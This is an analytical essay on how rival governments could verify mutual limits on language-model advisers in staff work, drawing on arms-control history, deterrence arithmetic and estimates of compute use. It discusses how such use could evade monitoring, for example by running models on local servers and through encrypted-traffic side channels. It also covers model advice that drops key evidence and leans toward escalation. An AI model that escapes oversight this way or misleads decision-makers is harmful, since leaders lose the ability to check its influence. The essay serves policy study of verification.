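# Verifying Reciprocal Limits on AI Advice Inside Rival Governments

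## What would a limit on AI advice say, and has anyone agreed to one?

A language-model adviser is software of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude that officials use to summarise, analyse, draft or recommend, while a person keeps the formal decision. Such advisers are already entering government. In late 2024, according to Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026), the AI company Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. The contractor Scale AI adapted a Meta model into "Defense Llama", which it advertised for work such as planning military operations. China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told the broadcaster VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

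This kind of help worries people because it can be wrong in ways that a tired reader does not catch. The defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes a close call in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when a false AI-generated intelligence report almost brought Washington and Beijing to war. It also points to research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A state might reasonably want its rival's leaders to rely less on such software when missiles are on alert, and might offer to limit its own use in return. A reciprocal limit is a restriction of this kind that each of two rivals accepts on condition that the other does too.

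Any such bargain raises the question of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Arms controllers have long verified limits on missiles, which are large and sit in known places, but a language-model adviser is a file on a computer that may be in a locked office no foreigner has entered.

### One memo, from incoming reports to the leader's desk

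In an invented case, two coastguard ships collide at night near a disputed reef and a sailor dies. By four in the morning, one state's defence ministry holds about 600 items on the incident: radar tracks, intercepted radio calls, embassy cables and posts by fishermen. At seven, that state's leader will read one page about it.

A duty officer pastes the items into a language model in batches and asks for a two-page summary, which arrives within minutes. The summary leaves out a garbled radio call in which the other captain seems to report a steering failure, the only item that pointed to an accident. An analyst works from the summary and asks the model what the other side intended. Without the radio call, the model rates deliberate ramming as the most likely explanation and an accident as the least likely. A planner then gives the model both texts, asks for possible responses and gets four.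 The planner strikes out one as unworkable and asks which of the rest is best. The model recommends sending two frigates. The chief of staff cuts everything to a page, rewrites the opening in the house style and puts it on the leader's desk. The leader reads it, asks one question and initials the frigate option.

People handled the paper at every step and a person made the decision, but the model's output determined which reports counted, what the collision meant and which responses the leader could choose from. All of this is advisory use, meaning any use of a language-model adviser in staff work or in advice to leaders. Erskine and Miller, who study how AI may affect decisions to go to war, distinguish such "decision-support systems" from automated defences that could start a war on their own. They write that humans remain the final arbiters with decision support, but they still expect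 deference because of automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. Fluent prose probably makes the bias worse, because readers mistake a statistical prediction of the next piece of text for a reasoned judgement.

The leader in this story may not know that a model helped produce the page. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, raises this possibility for nuclear decisions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He argues that language models pose a more immediate risk than people assume, even though they may seem remote from nuclear weapons, because their output can shape the assessments behind nuclear advice.

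Each request to the model in that ministry was an act of inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Training a leading model occupies a large computing centre for weeks or months, but answering the duty officer takes a server, or a good desktop machine running a smaller model, a few seconds or minutes. If the ministry rents its model over a network, the company that provides it may have a log of the requests, which would help anyone checking what happened. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a ministry can then run it without the developer's knowledge. Meta's Llama models, from which Scale AI built its military version, are open-weight.

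An outsider would look for a signature, an observable trace that distinguishes one activity from others, such as the heat of a missile's exhaust at launch. Someone with access to the machine could ask for attestation, a statement the device produces about the software it is running and signs cryptographically with a secret key stored inside it. A person without the key cannot easily forge that statement.

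### Five possible limits

Negotiators could word a limit on AI advice in at least five ways, and the wording determines what an inspector would have to find.

| Limit | What would violate it | What evidence would show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No model use in a named function, such as advice on nuclear use | Any request to a model in the course of that work, even for a summary | A log entry, a file or a witness, from any machine within the staff's reach |
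| A human must decide | An order that takes effect without a person's approval | Records of the order, or a command system built to act without approval |
| A human-written option must accompany the model's | A paper with model-drafted options only, or a supposedly human option that a model drafted | Dated drafts, logs of requests, the testimony of the named author |
| Only tested models may be used | Use of an untested model, or of a tested one that someone has since altered | A mismatch between the test record and an attestation from the machine in use |
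| Model-drafted text must be disclosed to the leader | Model text that reaches the leader without a mark | Comparison of the final paper with the drafts and logs behind it |

A ban on using models in a named function looks the strictest, and a single authentic log entry would prove a breach. Compliance is harder to prove, because one forgotten laptop is enough to break the ban. The difficulty of showing that nothing relevant happens outside the declared places and machines is called the completeness problem. The boundaries of the function are also a problem. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. A ban on models in "decision-making" would still allow them in monitoring and planning, the stages at which the steering failure dropped out of the reef memo.

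Widening the ban to cover all five functions would still miss some cases. The reef memo began as conventional staff work, and nobody was thinking about nuclear weapons. If the crisis had grown, the same summary could have ended up in a nuclear briefing. Shanahan specifically warns about this route, and notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, with many more networks feeding into them. Drafters would have to choose between a narrow ban, which model-written text could get around through conventional staff work, and a broad one, which would cover much of a defence ministry's daily paperwork.

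The rule that a human must decide avoids these problems by not restricting the memo. It applies only to the last step, so a leader who approves whatever the model proposes complies fully. An inspector with full access to the files could not easily tell such a leader from a careful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful leader would independently arrive at the model's favoured option nine times in ten. Over five decisions in a crisis, the careful leader would approve the model's choice every time with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, while the uncritical leader would certainly do so. Five approvals out of five are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from the uncritical leader, which is weak evidence. Twenty out of twenty would be about eight times as likely, but few leaders decide on the use of force twenty times.

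Negotiators could try to strengthen the rule by adding, for example, a minimum reading time or a duty to consult the original reports. Each such requirement shifts the rule's focus from the moment of decision to the staff work before it, where compliance is harder to check.

One such move is to require a human-written option, which gives the leader something to compare with the model's proposal. In the reef case, an officer working directly from the 600 items might have found the garbled radio call. An officer who read the model's summary first would start with the same gap in the evidence. A staff that likes the model's answer could also meet the requirement with a deliberately weak alternative. The finished text is poor evidence of who composed it, because anyone can retype a paragraph from a screen, so verification would have to rely on dated drafts and people's word.

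A testing limit applies to the software rather than the memo. Two rivals might agree on a set of simulated crises and a ceiling for how often an approved model may recommend nuclear use in them. The tester would compute a fingerprint of the model file, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and the machines in use could attest that their file has the same fingerprint. This is probably the limit best suited to technical proof, but it would not have helped much with the reef memo. The same model gives different answers to "what explains the collision?" and "assume the collision was deliberate; what should we do?", so a matching fingerprint is little guide to the advice unless the test also fixes the instructions and documents the model receives. Further training on a ministry's own material, like the training that turned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, would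 produce a new file that needs a new test.

Disclosure is the mildest of the five, and Shanahan already proposes that the United States adopt a version of it on its own. He writes that national security leaders should, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure of any generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Unlike the other four limits, this one protects the state's own leader from being deceived by an unmarked page, so the leader has every reason to want it kept whatever the rival does. It is less clear what counts as "model-drafted". In the reef case, the chief of staff rewrote the opening and the planner deleted an option. After a few more edits, the page may contain none of the model's sentences but still use its selection of facts. A workable rule would therefore have to cover summaries and analysis as well as wording. The mark would then soon appear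 on nearly everything, and leaders may stop noticing it.

### What governments have agreed

Of these five, only the rule that a human must decide has a counterpart in what the United States and China have agreed. The wording that comes closest to covering advice is in a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted at the United Nations in 2022. They promised, as Shanahan quotes it, human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". On a natural reading, "informing" covers the briefing as well as the order. But the paper contains no mention of AI, and a duty officer who pastes reports into a model still counts as human involvement. The US State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but left nuclear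 weapons out of the final version.

In September 2024, delegates at a summit in Seoul on military AI promised, in another non-binding text, to keep nuclear weapons under human control. China did not join them, as GZERO Media reported in *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most precise public commitment both governments have made on the subject. Shanahan calls it nonbinding and thinks it draws attention away from the harder problem of AI in the information that reaches leaders.

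Chinese officials have since spoken often of human control, but usually in general terms or about weapons. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, insisted on human primacy in military AI and human control of all relevant weapon systems, according to *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a report in China Daily by the state news agency Xinhua. His demand for control of weapon systems would not cover AI's use in staff papers.

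The September 2026 summit in Washington addressed AI more broadly but in less specific terms. The Chinese readout, as quoted by War on the Rocks, says that "AI must be kept under human control", but that line doesn't mention nuclear weapons, armed forces or advice. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI, which it called "super intelligence", or SI, the term President Donald Trump prefers. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

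Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military decisions. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, gives two versions of it. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The other is narrower, committing the two sides only to begin "no major military operation" unless a human is involved. Both versions cover more than the Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear use, but they require only human involvement in a decision, whereas the presidents spoke in Lima of human control over it.

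Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this account. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that, just after the talks, the United States had not yet published its own account. VOA reported the following week that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the meeting.

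China's silence does not necessarily mean that it denies the November understanding. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to print, or Bessent may have given the usual Chinese phrase a military meaning. The silence is still notable because when Bessent spoke in May 2026 of a planned dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it at a news briefing, as The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) records. The only public evidence for the November understanding is one American official's television interview.

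The reef memo passes even Bessent's broadest version because a human launched the operation and humans were involved from four in the morning onwards. It would also pass the Lima test if it had concerned a nuclear strike, provided that the leader made the final choice. The two governments have restricted delegating decisions to machines, but not taking advice from them. In his interview with VOA, Liao worried that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Such a definition would help against delegation, but a commander could still make the decision by following the machine's recommendation.

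Neither government has published any arrangement for verification. The September measures have no verification or enforcement mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks. For the November measures, the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be…*. The omission matters little with commitments this limited, since few leaders want to let a machine run a war and a promise not to do so would barely constrain them.

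A limit that covered advice would require a greater sacrifice. An obvious objection is that a state that gives up a useful tool while its rival secretly keeps it puts itself at a disadvantage and gets nothing in return. A state should therefore not restrict itself when it cannot check whether its rival has done the same.

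## How certain would each side need to be?

Monitors have some probability of catching a violation, which that objection overlooks by treating checking as something a state either can or cannot do. Each government has to decide what probability is high enough. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban. They could not agree whether foreign inspectors should make three or seven visits a year.

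### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion, but experts could not always tell a small one from an earthquake without going to the site. William Foster, head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, according to notes by the CIA director, John McCone, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster thought other intelligence might explain up to half of them. Washington had earlier wanted 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unexplained events. By the spring of 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

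The two governments had arrived at their numbers in different ways. Washington reasoned that each extra visit raised the chance of catching a secret test. Khrushchev thought inspection unnecessary and told Kennedy he had offered a quota only for the sake of agreement, in a reply quoted in the published text of Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He saw each extra visit as another opening for spies, and later wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In a joint letter to Khrushchev, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning".

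Foster's staff believed that Moscow could probably get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 30 events a year remain unexplained, and inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test when they reach the site. If one of the 30 is a test, seven inspections have a 23 per cent chance of finding it, and three have a 10 per cent chance. Now suppose six are tests, which is about the number that one American weapons laboratory thought it needed to develop a new kind of bomb. Seven inspections then have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one, and three have a 50 per cent chance.

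None of these figures is close to certainty, and officials in Washington disagreed about whether they were good enough. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records a February meeting with Kennedy at which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that six or eight to ten inspections would make it sufficiently likely that no significant test escaped detection. McCone thought that the Soviet Union could avoid detection by spreading a useful series of tests over several locations. McNamara argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one, though he did not claim that the system would catch every test.

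Critics of the ban also argued, as the National Academies recount, that a country could explode a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which by some calculations would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces the work would leave, so opponents of the ban could pick the assumptions that suited them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. He concludes that three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures from a seismologist. That is mostly right, although the original request for 20 did rest on a calculation. That calculation began with a decision to sample one event in five, which was also a judgement.

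A compromise on five visits might not have saved the ban, since the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would host. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, but did not ban underground tests.

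American officials later stated their standard when defending the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. An American negotiator urging the Senate to approve the treaty said it contained the measures needed to detect "any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately", according to a text filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. This standard allows small violations and late discoveries as long as they do not change the military balance before the injured side can react.

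People can still disagree about which violations are significant. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty that limited missile defences. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the radar a clear-cut violation with no military significance. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, listed it among the most serious of the violations they considered militarily significant.

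For AI advice, the judgement would be harder still, because the amount of use is a poor guide to its importance. A clerk who runs a year of press digests through a model may break a ban 1,000 times without affecting any decision. In the reef case, a few minutes of use were enough to lose the one radio call that mattered.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

A simple model shows how the required probability depends on the stakes. Let G be what a government gains if it cheats and nobody notices, L what it loses if its rival catches it, and p the probability that its rival does. Compliance counts as zero. A government that cheats gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it expects (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating is a bad bet when that sum is below zero, which means when

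p > G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 4, monitors need to catch more than 20 per cent of violations to deter cheating. If G is 1 and L is only 0.25, they need to catch more than 80 per cent. Monitors who catch half of all violations would therefore deter the first government but not the second. Much of the argument about inspections was about G and L, since even Khrushchev's three inspections, with their 50 per cent chance of detection in the example above, would have deterred a series of six tests if exposure harmed Moscow more than the tests benefited it.

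Negotiators who cannot raise p can try to raise L, but this would be difficult with AI advice because few governments would break off relations over someone using a model on a laptop in a planning office. The most likely penalty is that the rival also starts using models again, so L would roughly equal the value of the rival's restraint to the violator. G is also uncertain, and it may not be positive because AI advice can mislead its user.

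The condition also leaves out false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a violation is 20 per cent before anyone looks, and that monitors detect 30 per cent of violations but wrongly raise the alarm in 10 per cent of cases where a state is complying. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are violations, and the monitors raise 60 correct alarms. In the other 800, the state is complying and the monitors raise 80 false alarms. Of the 140 alarms, 60 are correct, so an alarm raises the estimated chance of a violation from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. The monitors raise no alarm in the other 860 cases, but 140 of these are violations, so the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate only to about 16 per cent.

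After such an alarm, a leader should still think the rival is more likely innocent than guilty, and a leader who hears no alarm learns very little. Five years in a row without an alarm would lower the estimated probability of guilt to about 7 per cent, but only if each year were an independent test. A hidden machine that monitors miss in the first year will probably escape them in the second for the same reason.

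False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) makes this point about arms agreements in general. In the simple model, if the rival punishes every alarm and a complying state sets one off with probability f, the threshold rises to (G + fL) / (G + L). With f at 10 per cent, the two thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent become 28 and 82 per cent. Detecting 30 per cent of violations would therefore be just enough to deter a government that has four times as much to lose as to gain, but its rival still could not tell whether it was complying.

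A government that mainly wants to deter its rival from breaking a limit on AI advice can accept weak monitoring if the penalty is severe. It needs much better evidence if it wants to know during a crisis whether the other leader's briefing came from a model.

### A violation that takes minutes

Breakout time is how long a state needs to go from compliance to a significant violation. The longer it is, the more chances monitors have to notice. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the size of the ships and the years it took to build them, which gave spies and newspapers plenty of time to notice. In their formal model of an arms agreement, a state needs closer monitoring if it can arm faster and more reliably, or if its new weapons would shift the balance of power further.

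Monthly checks are much less likely to catch brief use of software than the slow construction of a warship. If each check has only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a battleship under construction, and the ship takes three years to build, independent checks will catch it about 98 per cent of the time. If a ministry uses a forbidden model only during a three-day crisis, the chance that a monthly check falls within those three days is about one in ten. If that check is equally poor, the overall chance of detection is about 1 per cent.

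Moving from compliance to violation may take no longer than opening a program. In the reef case, an inspector who found the log a month later would have proved the violation, but long after the frigates had sailed. That would be too late by the standard American officials used for the INF Treaty.

The position is slightly better than this suggests. A staff that has never worked with a model will probably use it badly on the first night, and technicians may have to link the system to cables and radar reports before it is useful. This preparation takes weeks and leaves traces. But if the ban covered only advice on nuclear use, a ministry could prepare legally by having officers practise every day on conventional staff work, and they could then switch to nuclear questions in a few seconds. A ban across the whole ministry would lengthen the breakout time by making that practice a violation, but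 both sides would give up far more of a useful tool.

A government can also respond quickly to a breach. If it discovers that its rival is secretly using an AI adviser, it can restart its own the same day, provided it has kept the software and the skills, whereas a navy that discovers a secret battleship needs years to build one. A quick response limits the lasting harm of a breach but cannot undo a decision already made in the crisis.

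### Why openness can frighten the side that opens up

Monitors could make up for a short breakout time by watching more closely, ideally all the time. Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms agreements fail over monitoring. In their account, monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be discovered that it isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), without revealing so much that the watching side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement). More access makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. If no level of access satisfies both, the two states keep arming even though each would be better off with a deal.

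In Coe and Vaynman's model, if access revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could always open up enough to prove it was complying. This assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which seems reasonable for missiles and factories but less so for a file that fits on a memory stick. AI advice may therefore fail the transparency requirement even if access would expose no other secrets. In the basic model one state arms and the other watches, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm, as two rivals under a reciprocal limit could.

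Iraq is their closest historical case to the problem of a leader's private office. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had helped conceal that work but also protected Saddam's life. American agents had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Tapes of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, a false alarm that contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

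Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this conflict between openness and safety, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Nobody can test that, and Iraq was an extreme case because Washington was trying to overthrow the government it wanted to inspect. The interwar evidence involves less hostility and also suggests that openness can conflict with safety. Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because visitors would have seen how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee, might have noticed the shortage.

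The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes make inspections acceptable to both sides. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, American officials proposed monitoring a single production site with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet position also changed, as political leaders in Moscow came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How dangerous openness seemed to these leaders therefore depended partly on whom they believed, and a similar change of mind could happen again.

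Together, the cases support a more modest conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not that fear of exposure caused every failure. Other scholars, including Gallagher, give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the other side refuses the access that would satisfy them.

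A limit on AI advice looks like a severe case of the problem. At the missile factory, a sensor could collect the evidence without exposing the secret. In the reef case, the log that would prove a violation also contains intercepted radio calls, embassy cables and the questions that worried the staff. A rival's intelligence service would want that log even without an agreement.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

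Better technology might ease the conflict by letting monitors learn more while seeing less, but Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks it can also make the conflict worse. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a set amount of computing in advance and allow it to be monitored. Each side would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own.

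He argues that analysts with good enough software could learn far more from the monitoring data than the agreement requires. A series of bare statements about chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements, those statements might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in an emergency. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival could infer from stored data years later. It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

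Daley offers reasoning and historical parallels for this loop rather than measurements, and there is evidence against a general rule. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making possible the first agreement to limit strategic missiles, in 1972, after similar talks had failed in 1964. But satellites need no permission or data from the state they observe. Daley's warning applies mainly to monitoring that depends on data from the inspected state, where better analysis makes the data more valuable to spies as well as inspectors.

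Daley first proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that monitoring technology should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government. He also wants experts to test claims about evasion under agreed conditions, with disclosed funding and independent repetition, so that opponents cannot revive a disproved loophole whenever agreement comes close. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the later comprehensive test ban spent two decades on joint trials. AI changes too fast for that, so he proposes short testing cycles that the two sides can revise. Finally, he wants chips to attest to their work during training, with rapid challenges and graduated penalties, so that a warning arrives before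 the model is complete. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

Daley chose training runs because they are large industrial events that need chips, power and coordination. Advice involves nothing on that scale, and his plan for catching a violation in progress would have to work within minutes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study a related obstacle, which is that most military technologies also have civilian uses.

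The fear of leakage carries over to advice, and is probably stronger there. Suppose a ministry reported only the number of requests it made to approved models each hour. The rival would learn from a jump at four in the morning that something had woken the staff, and could guess what it was from a count for each department. Publishing only monthly totals would hide the jump, but the rival would then learn nothing useful until the crisis was over.

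Joint testing carries over more easily because it does not require real secrets. The two sides could set up a mock planning office with invented documents, let one team try to smuggle model-written analysis into a briefing, and count how often the other team noticed. The rates measured in that setting would replace the guessed 30 and 10 per cent in the example above. Each government would still have to decide whether those rates were good enough.

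## What can outsiders see of a government's use of language models?

A government can look for signs of its rival's AI use before the two agree on any access, using satellite photographs, tenders, newspapers, tapped cables and spies. It might learn that a ministry has adopted language models, how heavily staff use them, what work they use them for, or whether a model's answer changed a decision. Under a ministry-wide ban, any sign of adoption would be a sign of cheating, but none of the five limits described earlier goes that far or caps the amount of use. An observer would therefore usually need evidence of what the models were used for or whether they influenced a decision.

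### How much computing does advice need?

Analysts can estimate the size of a data centre from its cooling equipment and power lines. How useful that estimate is depends on how much computing a ministry needs for AI advice. Suppose 5,000 officials each send a model 40 requests a day, and each request and its answer total 2,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. The ministry would use 5,000 × 40 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens a day.

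A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The day's work is therefore

4 × 10⁸ × 37 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern AI chip, or accelerator, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30 per cent of that speed it performs 2.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the ministry would need little more than one chip.

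The speed is about right, since Epoch AI gives 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100. But the 30 per cent figure applies to training. Chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes they reach only about 10 per cent.

Engineers have also measured how fast real systems run. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the open-source group LMSYS, reports that a server with eight H100s could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 73,700 and 14,800 for its own service, which ran on servers with H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis measured 982 tokens a second per chip on the newer H200 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*. Their *AI Inference Overview* reports that the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, with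 1.6 trillion parameters, wrote only 117 tokens a second per chip on the B200 when users got fast replies.

The following results use these figures and assume that three-quarters of the ministry's tokens are material the model reads and the rest are its answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Accelerators working around the clock |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 30 per cent | 1.1 |
| H100, at the 10 per cent that Epoch AI assumes | 3.5 |
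| Rates measured by LMSYS | 0.9 |
| Rates reported by DeepSeek | 1.0 |
| H200 rate from SemiAnalysis, for all tokens | 4.7 |
| V4 Pro on the B200, from SemiAnalysis | 9.9 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but even the largest number of chips would fit in two ordinary servers. The measured rates come from busy systems that handle many requests at once, and a ministry's single, lightly used server would have lower rates. The ministry would also need enough memory to load the model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the ministry would need at least nine H100s, although they would be idle for most of the day.

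Two servers of that kind draw about 20 kilowatts at full load. The requests themselves take even less energy. Epoch AI estimates 0.3 watt-hours for a typical question with a 500-token answer, so 200,000 such questions a day would use 60 kilowatt-hours, about as much as two American households.

The example understates the load in some ways. Officials work at roughly the same hours, which could triple the load at busy times. Many newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In tests described in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, these models used an average of 543.5 tokens per question, compared with 37.7 for standard models. According to IntuitionLabs' summary of a Microsoft study, a long, reasoned answer uses about 13 times as much energy as a typical one.

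Long documents increase energy use further. Epoch AI estimates almost 40 watt-hours for an input of 100,000 tokens, more than 100 times its figure for a short question. The duty officer's 600 items in the reef case would exceed that length at 200 words each. Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, can also multiply energy use. Multiplying a threefold peak by a thirteenfold increase for reasoning, and by another factor of two or three for documents and agents combined, gives a factor of about 100.

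The ministry would then need between 100 and 1,000 chips. Epoch AI allows up to 1.5 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the building's overheads, so at that rate the chips would draw between 150 kilowatts and 1.5 megawatts. Newer chips would draw somewhat more. Epoch AI says that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, and a large AI data centre can draw several hundred megawatts.

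At the top of that range, an old office building would need a new power connection and more cooling to take an extra 1.5 megawatts, and a satellite might detect the construction. The ministry could avoid this by putting the machines in a military data centre that already has enough power and cooling. The chips would not stand out in sales figures either, since manufacturers make several million a year.

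Even an observer who found the servers would learn only the scale of the computing, because the same machines can translate intercepted calls, check invoices or advise on a nuclear strike. Power sensors attached to the chips might narrow down what the machines are being used for, but a rival can't install them without the government's permission.

### What the cables carry

If the ministry rents its model from a company, its requests travel over networks that a rival may be able to tap. The ministry's daily total is under two gigabytes at four or five bytes per token, less than many films. Encryption hides the words, but a rival tapping the network could still see which company's servers the ministry contacts and the size and timing of the data packets.

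Packet sizes and timings alone can reveal whether an encrypted conversation with a chatbot is about a chosen subject. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or describe software they trained to detect this, which worked well against most of the 28 models they tried. Some providers responded by adding random filler to their answers.

Network traffic to and from a language model is one of the few external traces that could show what a government uses the model for. A spy service might, for example, train software to recognize the traffic produced by questions about nuclear targets. But it would need to tap the right line, and the answers would have to cross that line a few words at a time. If a ministry runs the model on a server in its own building, none of this traffic leaves the building.

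### What governments say they are buying

Much of what is public about the American government's use of language models comes from officials who wanted to publicize it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts that the Pentagon gave Google a $200 million contract for AI in July 2025. In December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that began with a version of Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested uses ranging from drafting letters to analysing drone footage, according to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026).

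A memo announcing Hegseth's AI strategy in January 2026 promised leading models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal for Elon Musk's Grok that February and partnerships with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

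These announcements confirm adoption and roughly indicate the intended scale. They show little about purpose, since a platform open to three million people will serve staff in very different jobs, from cooks to nuclear planners. They can also omit the supplier. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises openly available material, but that the agency's technology chief would not name the companies behind its models.

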